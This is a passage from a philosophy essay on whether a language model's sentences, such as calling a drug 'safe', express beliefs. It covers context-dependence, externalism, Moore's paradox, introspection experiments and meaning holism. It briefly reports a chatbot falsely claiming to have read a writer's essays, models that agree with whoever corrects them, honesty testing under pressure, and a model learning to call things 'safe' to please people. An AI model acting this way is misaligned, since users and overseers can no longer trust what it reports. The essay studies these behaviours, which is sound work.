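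"Safe" depends on context, as "tall" does, because a drug is safe for some person or group. In the pharmacist's chat, that is most likely the patient with weak kidneys. On the customer line, where nobody has mentioned a patient, the same sentence may mean only that the drug is safe for most people, which could be true. The two chats might therefore not contradict each other, even if the model's beliefs and the standing meaning of "safe" are the same in both.

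Slips may not prove as much as Stone and Stojnić want. A person who says "rats" by mistake usually means what she says at other times, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that her slips have a meaning only because of this. But their own position makes it awkward to criticise a model. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, "every word", when it had not retrieved them. Most of us would call that false, and a meaningless string can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it is false only on the interpretation we pretend it has.

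On either view, the pharmacist can take the sentence to mean that the drug is safe, either because it does mean that or because it is useful to pretend that it does. Neither view settles whether the model means it, a question that Stone and Stojnić expressly set aside. Meaningful sentences reveal less about a system's mind if the system needs less to produce them.

### New names

The meaning of a model's sentences would be better evidence that it has a mind if the model could do something with language that requires a mind. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) look for such a case. They start from a view they call bibliotechnism, that models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. A photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to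 the poet because a causal chain connects it to a word that somebody wrote.

Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but bibliotechnism can explain why many of these are meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces "Shakespeare" in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with a random name from its data. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful. Its words inherit their meanings from human text, and the program reliably preserves the grammar. A language model is much more complicated, but it may likewise preserve whatever makes human text intelligible.

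The reference of an invented name is harder to explain, because the name has no human source. In a case that Stone and Stojnić discuss, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to give a real historical figure a new name and describe the person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and a natural explanation is that the model intended it to. An interpretationist who accepted that explanation would credit the model with the intention, and presumably with some beliefs about Robespierre.

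Stone and Stojnić reply with the example of a person playing the same game. A friend wants to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but misremembers her history and gives Robespierre's biography instead. They judge that her text is still about Robespierre. If so, the description fixes who the name refers to, and the model's text can be about Robespierre without any intention behind it.

Not everyone will share that judgement. The friend could protest that she was talking about Barras and got the facts wrong, and many listeners would accept this. Still, the example is weak evidence of an intention as long as the description alone could explain it. A stronger test would be to introduce false claims about Marion Starlight later in the conversation and see whether the model corrects them using the facts of Robespierre's life. If it did, the description could not explain the corrections,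 because it would no longer fit him.

### Meaning from the community

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1975 by imagining a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a compound other than H₂O. In 1750, before anyone could have told the liquids apart, a person on Earth and her double on the other planet might have had the same things going on in their heads when they said "water", but one was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Putnam added that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community with experts who could tell them apart.

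Tyler Burge extended the idea to beliefs in 1979. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge concludes that the man had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other condition that he called "arthritis". If the man had been the same internally but had grown up in a community that also used "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh, his words would have expressed a different belief, which might have been true.

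Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have applied externalism to language models. Their argument, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye present it, uses someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which she read on an unreliable website. She is wrong, since Gödel proved it, but her belief is still about Peano because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model also got its words from people who use them to refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word's reference requires intending to use the word as others do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to use it for his pet aardvark, so he no longer refers to the person others call Napoleon.

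They also imagine a community that writes exactly what English speakers write but means something very different. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights as one trained on ours, and from this they infer that models respond only to patterns in text. But Putnam's doubles were also identical inside, and he argued that they still meant different things. An externalist would expect the same of two identical models if they had learned their words from communities that meant different things by them.

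If externalism holds for models, we can treat the model that links "safe" to regulatory approval as Burge treats the man with arthritis. We can say that it has a false belief about safety, in the pharmacist's sense of the word, rather than a true belief about approval. Its concept would then match hers, and she would be right to say that it believes the drug is safe.

She would still have trouble predicting what the model will do. Burge's patient may ask for arthritis treatment for his thigh. Similarly, the model may recommend an approved drug without asking about the patient's kidneys, and may change its verdict when the regulator does but not when injuries are reported. Its belief has the same content as the pharmacist's but a different conceptual role, meaning that the model uses it differently in reasoning. Externalism may therefore make her conclusion about the model's belief true but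 much less useful for predicting its behavior.

The patient's readiness to accept correction also matters to Burge's case, and researchers could test a model for it. They could tell the model that pharmacists don't call an approved drug safe if it damages weak kidneys, and see whether it withdraws its claim. Models tend to agree with users, so the researchers should also tell it, in a separate chat, that "safe" just means approved. A model that accepted both corrections would be deferring to whoever corrected it, not to pharmacists. As with the boot, externalism also doesn't settle which community's usage counts on the customer line, where the company has set its own rule for the word.

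### Assertion and Moore's paradox

Even a sentence with a settled meaning may not be an assertion. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did", although both halves could be true. Saying the same of someone else is not odd. A common explanation is that asserting the first half expresses a belief that the speaker then denies having.

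Zheng and colleagues used this paradox to test whether models consider what a speaker is doing with her words. Their test covered eleven open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. From 200 simple statements they built sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", told each model that a speaker had sincerely said one, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models judged that these sentences made less sense than harmless ones ("but that's okay") but more sense than contradictions ("but it isn't"), as people do. Rewording the paradoxical sentences did not generally make the models more accepting of them.

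In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. On average, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned in writing first, compared with 6 for the harmless sentences, and by 40 when they did not, compared with 15. So the models were sensitive to whether Robin was asserting the statement or only reading it aloud.

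To find out whether the models got there by thinking about Robin's state of mind, Zheng and colleagues used a standard theory of how listeners interpret speakers. A listener who hears an utterance u works out how likely it is that the speaker is in state s from

P(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P(u | s)

where P(s) is how likely the state was beforehand and P(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that state would be to say u. If a speaker in some state would never say u, the listener must rule that state out, however common it is. The researchers asked each model what Robin would say in each of twelve states, and separately which states she might be in, given what she had said.

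The two sets of answers were inconsistent. In one state, Robin's evidence shows that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. An example is a visitor on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and still expects to fall. Most models answered that Robin would say what she believed, against her evidence. Most also ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when given that sentence, the same models included the frightened visitor among the people who might have said it. With written reasoning, the model families accepted between 27% and 58% of the states in which they had answered that a speaker would never use the sentence.

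The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their traces, and no model reasoned in any trace from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the mismatch between speaker and listener does not depend on that reasoning. Larger models may do better.

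The models were judging Robin's sentences, so the study doesn't settle whether the models' own statements are assertions. But it weakens any evidence drawn from a model never saying "This drug is safe, but I don't believe it." The model may avoid the sentence simply because it has learned that such sentences are odd, whatever it believes about the drug.

### Reports about internal states

The pharmacist could ask the model whether it believes that the drug is safe, but the answer may not tell her anything new. According to some philosophers, people answer "Do I believe that it is raining?" by considering whether it is raining, without examining their own minds. A model that worked this way would say "I believe the drug is safe" whenever it would say "The drug is safe", and the same pressures would affect both statements. A self-report is extra evidence only if it depends on the model's internal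 state in some way that the plain statement does not.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on something about its internal state that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must produce the report by representing that state as its own. Accuracy isn't enough, because a program that printed "My activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be highly accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting way.

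One earlier experiment seemed to show that models can report on conflicts among their own beliefs. Its designers gave models text that contradicted a fact they knew, such as a claim that Rome is the capital of France. They used the models' activations to measure how strongly the stored and supplied answers competed, sorted the measurements into three groups, and had the models predict the group from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the initial embeddings of the two answers, "Paris" and "Rome". The classifier predicted the group for the strength of Gemma 3's stored answer correctly 55% of the time, compared with 48% for the model itself. The models could therefore have done this well by relying on cues in the words, such as how common each name is.

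Other experiments avoid this problem by changing a model's activations without changing the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them. On some trials he added a vector associated with a concept, such as bread, to the activations, then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one. In trials with an injection, Qwen3 reported it in up to 54% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 in up to 32%, depending on the layer. But Qwen3 named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama 3.1 at most 13%.

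Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected injections about as often as before, but at the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in its replies than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that they name the right concept mainly because the injected vector makes them more likely to talk about it. If that holds for beliefs, a model might detect a change in itself without being able to say that it now believed the drug was harmless.

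In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity to content. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The concepts it picked out carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits, so the model had partial access at best. Lederman and Mahowald object that the design does not clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it.

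When a model reports that a concept was injected into its activations, it may only be responding to something odd in general. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had distinguished injections from normal trials reasonably well, but they often reported these prompts as injections. They still couldn't reliably tell the two apart when given a separate option for interference through the text.

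Models can sometimes report where a change in their activations occurred, but this too may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3, an open model, nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them and asked which it was. The finished base model, with no post-training as an assistant, was right 89.6% of the time in the most favourable setting, compared with 11.1% by chance. But a simple probe could find the sentence with 98.3% accuracy very early in training, when the model's own answers were no better than chance, and the probe beat chance even on a network with random weights. The disturbance is so easy to detect that a model can report its location without any wider access to its own processing.

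These experiments create an artificial disturbance, but Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied states that arise in ordinary conversation. They fitted probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and followed each model through 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, they used a side branch, which left the conversation unchanged, to ask the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for instance on how happy it was. On average, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose over the conversation while the probes' scores fell.

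The ratings matched the probes better after the model was asked the question. Where the two were reliably linked, a probe read before the question explained 2% of the variation in the ratings, and one read just as the model began its answer explained 13.6%. Asking the question had changed the model's state, but a question about the length of its last reply shifted the probes just as much, so the effect did not depend on mentioning feelings. Even after the question, a rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any other probe in only 9 of 32 cases.

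This result may not carry over to beliefs, which may be steadier than moods, or to models larger than the small ones tested. But if asking "Are you sure that it's safe?" disturbs a model in the same way, a sincere answer could describe the state the question produced rather than the one behind the original advice. The pharmacist couldn't tell which from the answer, but researchers could compare the model's activations from before and after she asked.

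## Meaning holism and why it threatens the inference

Suppose the pharmacist is right that "This drug is safe" expresses a belief the model has about the painkiller. She still has to assume that the concept behind its word "safe" matches hers. The concepts could differ because the model uses the word oddly, for instance for any approved drug. According to meaning holism, they could also differ when the model calls exactly the same drugs safe as she does, because the two disagree about something else, such as how kidneys clear drugs from the blood.

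### Atomism, molecularism and holism

Philosophers disagree about how much of the rest of a language, or of a mind, helps to give a word its meaning.

Atomists think that a word's meaning doesn't depend on its relations to other words. On a simple atomist theory, "dog" means dog because dogs cause people to say "dog". The philosophers Fodor and Lepore point out in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that if this is right, a language could apparently have a word that means what "dog" means even if it had no other words.

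Molecularists think that a word's meaning depends on a small number of other words. *Holism* (Block, 1998) gives the example of "bachelor", which a molecularist might define as "man who has never married". A person may understand "and" if she is ready to infer "p" from "p and q", and "p and q" from "p" together with "q". Two people who agree about little else can share these concepts, because they need only a few inferences in common.

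Holists think that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a chain of links from "squirrel" to "animal", "koala" and "Australia" that could extend to every other word. Strict holism implies that a change in the meaning of any word changes the meanings of all the rest. Holists about the mind think that the content of a belief likewise depends on its place among all the others.

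### From evidence to meaning

Philosophers often trace holism to two papers about scientific evidence. In a 1950 essay reprinted in *Logical Positivism*, Carl Hempel considered the hypothesis that the agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped. This hypothesis predicts that people will see rods under a microscope only when it is combined with other assumptions, including a theory of how microscopes work. Hempel concluded that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in its logical relations to all the other statements in its language and to possible observations.

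In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that our statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". When an observation conflicts with what we believe, we can choose which belief to give up. A visitor who finds no brick houses on Elm Street will normally stop believing that there are any, but she could keep the belief by deciding that she was hallucinating. Quine even said that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". He later called this needlessly strong, but *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* (Verhaegh) argues that Quine never really changed his mind.

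The view that we test claims together is holism about evidence. Block explains that it leads to holism about meaning only if we add the logical positivists' doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is the method of confirming it. On this doctrine, if confirming a sentence takes a whole theory, its meaning depends on the whole theory too. Someone who rejects the doctrine can accept that scientists need optics to find out whether a bacterium is rod-shaped, but deny that "rod-shaped" means something different to people with different views about optics.

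Holism also differs from context-dependence. If two speakers are both comparing a whale with other animals, they share a context, but according to a holist they can still mean different things by "large" because they have different beliefs.

### The argument

Fodor and Lepore set out, and reject, an argument from the importance of inferences to holism. With two more steps, it becomes an argument about language models:

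1. A concept's links to other beliefs and inferences make it the concept it is.
2. No principled line separates the links that fix a concept from the links that only record what someone believes.
3. So all of a concept's links help to fix it.
4. A language model's links differ from ours.
5. So the same sentence expresses one belief in the model and a different belief in us.

Suppose Nora and Tom both say "Whales are large", but Tom thinks that whales are fish. When they hear that there is a whale in the bay, Tom infers that it has gills, while Nora infers that it has lungs and must come up for air. If a concept is defined by its links to other concepts, these inferences may help determine what each of them means by "whale".

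The obvious response, that Tom shares Nora's concept but is mistaken about whales, works only if we can separate the links that fix a concept from the links that record opinions. On this argument, we can't. If we can't, Tom's link between "whale" and "fish" helps fix his concept, so his concept differs from Nora's and "Whales are large" expresses a different belief when he says it. His "fish" also includes whales and his "mammal" excludes them, so those concepts differ from Nora's too, as do any concepts linked to them.

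### Whether links fix concepts

An example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege gives one reason to think that links matter. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but a person can deny that the Morning Star is the Evening Star without contradicting herself. If meaning were only a relation between words and things, the two phrases would mean the same thing. They seem to differ because they support different inferences, for example about when to look for the planet. Block adds that physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, while learning to solve problems, rather than from definitions in words they already know.

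Atomists reply that causes, rather than a speaker's other beliefs, can fix what a word means. Some say that "whale" means whale because a chain of speakers leads back to someone who saw a whale and named it. But that person was also looking at a mammal, an animal and a large grey thing, so she must have had some belief about what kind of thing she was naming.

Other atomists look at what causes people to use the word now. They have to explain why someone who shouts "Whale!" at a shark in the fog is mistaken, rather than correctly using a word that means *whale or shark in fog*. One proposal is to count only what people say in good conditions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, atomists have not agreed on any solution. Causal theories also have trouble with words such as "big" and "unless", which people rarely use on their own to label something. "Safe" is more like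 "big" than "whale" in this respect, so the pharmacist may not be able to rely on atomism even if it is right about "whale".

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Piantadosi and Hill defend language models by arguing that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People have concepts of justice, prime numbers and quarks that they didn't get directly from perception, and a model can learn the relations between such concepts from text. This is a good reason to think that a model's words can have meanings. But anyone who accepts it also accepts the first step of the argument that those meanings differ from ours.

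*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether this view applies to models, arguing that they don't process language in the way the view describes and that they lack representations of the world that come from outside language. The second objection is hard to reconcile with evidence in the same paper that models can learn structured representations of the world from text alone. For instance, the paper cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that Llama 2 models represent relations in space and time.

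### Whether we can separate meaning from belief

Molecularists think that only some links fix a concept. They can say that the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is part of the word's meaning, while a link to "dislikes commitment" is only an opinion about bachelors. Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true solely because of what its words mean, as "Bachelors are unmarried" seems to be, and synthetic if its truth also depends on how the world is. On a natural version of molecularism, only links that correspond to analytic truths fix a concept.

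Quine attacked the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. "Brutus killed Caesar" is true partly because of what happened in Rome and partly because "killed" doesn't mean *begat*. Quine thought that science as a whole depends on both language and experience, but that we can't divide the truth of a single statement into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from fact. If he is right, we can't define analytic truths as those whose factual part is empty. Nor can we define them as those that we would never give up, because people have proposed revising even a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics.

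The line between learning something new about a thing and changing the meaning of a word is hard to draw. For example, when zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, they could have been discovering something about whales or changing the meaning of "fish". A molecularist needs to say which, and Quine would doubt that there is an answer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have become more hopeful about finding a workable distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, but it remains controversial. Even that might not be enough for the molecularist. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, argues that there are too few analytic truths to tell many concepts apart. "Cats are grown-up kittens" has the same structure as "Dogs are grown-up puppies", so these truths distinguish cats from dogs only for someone who can already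 tell kittens from puppies. Similarly, it may be analytic that a safe drug is unlikely to do serious harm, but the model and the pharmacist might still differ over what counts as serious.

Even if nobody can draw a line between the links that count and those that don't, it doesn't follow that every link counts. Block points out that no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but we don't conclude that everyone is bald. Fodor and Lepore agree that the argument relies on a slippery slope at this step. Some links could matter a great deal to a concept and others hardly at all. Tom's belief that whales are fish might affect his concept of a whale, while his belief about when the next whale-watching boat leaves does not.

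Block nonetheless thinks the argument raises a real difficulty. If only analytic links can fix a concept, and no links are analytic, then no links fix any concept, which is as much a problem for holism as for molecularism. His solution is to deny that a link must be analytic to help fix a concept.

Fodor and Lepore argue from a related point that the case for holism fails whether or not there are analytic truths. They start from compositionality, the principle that a phrase's meaning depends only on its grammar and the meanings of its words. Someone may believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing that cows in general, or brown things in general, are dangerous. If every inference helped fix meaning, the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would be part of what the phrase means to her, but it doesn't seem to come from the meaning of either word. Fodor and Lepore conclude that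 only analytic inferences could fix meaning. If there are such inferences, we can separate meaning from belief, so the second step is false. If there are none, inferences don't fix meaning, so the first step is false.

Block replies that a holist can include "dangerous if brown" among the links that fix the meaning of "cow". The meanings of "brown" and "cow" then determine the meaning of "brown cow", and Fodor and Lepore can't exclude this link without assuming that holism is false. Holism is then consistent with compositionality, but only if every word's meaning contains a huge amount of information. Block accepts that we would need a further psychological theory to explain how people use such meanings to understand new sentences.

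### Communication, disagreement and changing one's mind

The best-known objection to holism is that it makes meanings too unstable. Fodor and Lepore think it implies that no two people ever share a belief and nobody ever changes their mind.

Suppose Nora says "Whales are not fish" and Tom says "Yes, they are." If they mean different things by "whale" and "fish", there is no single claim that he accepts and she rejects, though they seem to disagree. If she then shows him a whale's lungs and he changes his mind, he hasn't rejected the claim he used to accept, because the meanings of his words changed along with his opinion. She also couldn't have taught him anything by telling him that whales are mammals, because to understand her perfectly, he would have had to share all her beliefs already, including that one.

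Holism also makes reasoning and psychological generalisations puzzling. When people draw a new conclusion, they add a link, so the words in the conclusion no longer mean quite what they meant in the premises. Psychologists might also generalise that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will usually drink it. If no two people share that belief, the generalisation doesn't apply to people as a group. Block answers that psychologists can state laws without mentioning particular beliefs, such as that anyone who wants to achieve a goal and believes an action is necessary for it will try to perform that action.

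Research on language models would face the same problems. If the pressure in an honesty test such as MASK changed any of the model's beliefs even slightly, a strict holist would have to say that the model's statements with and without the pressure were not about the same claim, so they could not contradict each other. On this view, a researcher also couldn't say that a model had changed its mind about the painkiller after reading a trial report.

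These results are so implausible that they are good evidence against strict holism. But Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) note in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* that meanings could still be too unstable for communication on a weaker view, where a change in one word affects many other words rather than all of them.

### Whether similar concepts are enough

Many holists reply that people don't need identical concepts to understand each other. Nora and Tom agree on most things about whales, so their concepts are similar. If Tom says "Whales are large" and Nora concludes that he believes what she would mean by those words, she will be nearly right.

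Block describes a proposal by David Lewis that makes this idea more precise. Suppose that three links, A, B and C, are closely connected with a concept. Instead of requiring all three, we can say that a person has the concept if she has most of them:

(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

For "whale", the links might be that whales live in the sea, that they spout and that they are mammals. Nora has all three links and Tom has the first two, so both have the concept and can disagree about whether whales are mammals. But a looser definition also covers more concepts. Someone who used "whale" for sea lions could also count as having the concept, because sea lions live in the sea and are mammals.

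Fodor and Lepore object that meanings can be similar only if some are identical. To say that Nora and Tom both believe that whales live in the sea, we have to assume that they mean the same thing by "sea". A strict holist denies that they do. Block concedes that nobody has worked out which dimensions of similarity matter. Grindrod and colleagues try to avoid the problem by comparing the relative distances between words in a language model, which doesn't require identifying shared beliefs first.

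Another solution is to divide meaning into a word's role in reasoning, which is holistic, and what the word refers to. We could then say that Nora and Tom share the belief that whales live in the sea because their sentences are true in the same circumstances. We would still have to explain what connects the two parts of meaning. Fodor and Lepore ask why a word couldn't have the same role in reasoning as "water" and yet refer to the number four.

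Akeel Bilgrami proposes that only some beliefs matter in any conversation. If a host asks whether you would like sugar in your coffee, it matters that you both think sugar is sweet, but not what either of you thinks about how people make it. Likewise, if Nora and Tom are in a small boat, "Whales are large" is a warning that a whale could tip them over, and both understand it. This works only if both speakers treat the same beliefs as relevant. The pharmacist takes it for granted that a patient's kidneys matter to whether a drug is safe, but the model on the customer line may not.

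How similar two concepts need to be also depends on what they are used for. If the model's concept of safety matched the pharmacist's for 99 patients in every 100, the two concepts would be very similar overall. But she could not rely on that similarity if the remaining patients were the ones with weak kidneys.

### Different beliefs, same meaning

Even if every link helps to fix a concept, different sets of links can fix the same concept. Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, compares meanings to course grades. A student's final grade may depend on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but many combinations of marks lead to the same grade. If an A requires an average of 90, a student with marks of 95, 92 and 89 and a student with marks of 91, 90 and 95 both get an A.

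The meaning of "whale" could likewise depend on all of a person's beliefs:

meaning of "whale" = f(all of the person's beliefs)

Jackman uses "moderate holism" for the view that f is many-to-one, so f can give the same meaning for Nora's beliefs and Tom's even if they differ. Radical holists think f is one-to-one, so any change in belief changes meaning. Only radical holism leads to the problems with communication and disagreement.

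Jackman's example of a many-to-one function uses the principle of charity, which in its simplest form says that a word refers to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's beliefs true. Suppose Tom has six beliefs about whales: that they are large, live in the sea, spout, sing and are fish, and that the skeleton in the local museum belonged to one. If his word "whale" refers to whales, five of these are true. If it refers to sharks, only three are true, namely that they are large, live in the sea and are fish. So his word refers to whales. If he learns that whales are mammals, not fish, all six of his beliefs will be true of whales, and his word will still refer to them.

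Jackman gives more weight to beliefs that a person holds more deeply, because counting all beliefs equally is too crude. Someone who calls salamanders "lizards" may also believe, more firmly, that she uses the word as zoologists do. If so, the best interpretation is that she means lizards by it and is wrong about salamanders.

The many-to-one reply also shows that rejecting atomism and molecularism establishes little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism*, a holist could think that the meaning of "mug" depends on all our beliefs but doesn't change when we learn that a favourite mug is in the study rather than the kitchen. To rule this out, a radical holist needs a further theory of meaning, for example that a word's meaning is just the set of its links. Jackman accepts that his reply won't work for people who hold that theory.

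The reply is encouraging for the pharmacist, because the model could mean what she means by "safe" even if it is wrong about how long the painkiller stays in the blood. But, as with externalism, she could correctly identify what the model believes and still mispredict what it will recommend.

Enough changes in belief can also change a meaning. On the customer line, the model might call every product on the company's list safe, refuse to call anything else safe, and ignore reports of injuries. Reading "safe" as "on the list" might then make more of the model's beliefs about "safe" drugs true than reading it as "low-risk" would. To find out whether the meaning had changed, the pharmacist would need to know which of the model's links had changed and how much each one mattered.

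### Whether the argument proves too much

Applied to a doctor instead of a language model, the argument implies that the pharmacist can't learn what a doctor believes from the sentence "This drug is safe", since no two people have exactly the same beliefs about drugs. Yet she learns what doctors believe this way all the time, and can usually clear up a misunderstanding with a question or two. So either one of the argument's steps is false or the differences between people's concepts are usually too small to matter. Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) takes the second view. He accepts that holism has, in principle, the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it avoids them in practice.

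The argument therefore gives the pharmacist no special reason to distrust models unless their links differ from hers in ways a doctor's do not. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests one such difference, that people's concepts are grounded in their senses and in shared norms, while models learn only patterns in how people write. The point about the senses is less persuasive for concepts that people also learn largely from language. Tom may never have seen a whale, and the pharmacist probably learned about rare side effects by reading about them. The point about norms is stronger, because colleagues will correct a pharmacist who calls a harmful drug safe, and she may have to answer for the consequences. Developers correct models too, but if they reward answers that people like, a model could learn to use "safe" in a way that pleases them.

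In one respect, a model's concepts may be closer to ours than another person's are. Models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they pick up many of the links between concepts that people commonly express. A model whose training data includes a few encyclopedia articles about whales is unlikely to make Tom's mistake.

The kind of difference may matter more than the number. Doctors train similarly and spend years correcting one another, so a doctor who can explain how a painkiller works will probably know that weak kidneys make it more dangerous. A model may know far more pharmacology than any doctor but have gaps that no doctor would have. If so, its correct answers to ordinary questions are weaker evidence than a doctor's about how it will apply "safe" to an unusual patient, and the pharmacist should ask about such patients directly.

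A doctor's concepts also change slowly, because people usually revise a few beliefs at a time. Once the pharmacist knows what a doctor means by "safe", she can expect him to mean much the same next week, even if he has moved to another hospital. If a system prompt can change many of a model's links at once, she might have to work out what the model means by "safe" again each time it gets new instructions.

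## Working out belief and meaning together

To work out what a model means by "safe" under new instructions, the pharmacist needs to know some of its beliefs. But she learns what it believes mostly from what it says, and she can't use that evidence until she knows what its words mean. Philosophers studied this circular problem in people long before language models existed.

### One sentence, several explanations

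Suppose that a woman stands in bright sunshine and says, "It is raining." She may be mistaken, she may mean something else by "raining", or she may want to mislead. Each explanation combines a belief, a meaning and an aim:

| Explanation | What she believes | What her sentence means | Her aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | It is raining | It is raining | To tell the truth |
| Different meaning | It is sunny | It is sunny | To tell the truth |
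| Deception | It is sunny | It is raining | To mislead |

She would also say the same thing if she used "raining" to mean sunshine, wrongly believed that it was wet, and wanted to mislead. We can't tell from the sentence which combination is right, but if we knew two of the three unknowns, we could usually infer the third.

### Quine's translator

In 1960 Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai." The translator guesses that this means "Look, a rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing to other things and asking "Gavagai?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why Quine thought that no amount of testing would settle the translation. The speaker says yes when there is a rabbit and no when there is an owl, which supports "rabbit" but supports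 "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one.

The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to show that the speaker is talking about whole rabbits. But the translator first has to translate "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", he would also say yes if he were talking about parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. He thought the same was true of whole theories, since two translators could credit the speaker with different theories that agree about everything observable.

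Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never fully settles a scientific theory either, yet we still think there are facts about trees. Quine replied that once we choose a theory of the physical world, it settles the facts about trees but still leaves the translation open. His reply assumes that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are about observable behaviour, so someone who thinks that processes inside the speaker also matter can reject it.

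The pharmacist's doubts about "safe" are easier to resolve than the translator's about "gavagai", because she can ask the model whether approved drugs that harm patients are safe. The translator has no similar test for whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts", since wherever there is a rabbit, its parts are there too.

### Davidson and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson used the term "radical interpretation" for working out together what a stranger believes and what their words mean. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) assumes that the interpreter knows which sentences the speaker holds true but not what those sentences mean. Suppose a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, passes by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, which has its smaller mast further back. But if his eyesight is good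 and nothing blocks his view, he more probably uses "yawl" for boats you call ketches.

You can reach that conclusion only by assuming that your friend sees roughly what you see. Davidson's principle of charity generalizes this assumption. An interpreter should start by supposing that the speaker agrees with her about most things, and should assign meanings that make his sentences true, as far as she can tell, when he holds them true. She can attribute errors to him later, where she can explain them. Davidson thought that interpreters have to do this, because without some assumption about a stranger's beliefs they could not begin to work out what his words mean.

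### Lewis and the physical facts

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter much more to work with. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the workings of his brain and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposes six principles that a correct interpretation must more or less satisfy:

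- Charity: Karl believes and wants what we think he ought to, allowing for his evidence and training.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to have a convention of saying sentences only when they are true.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
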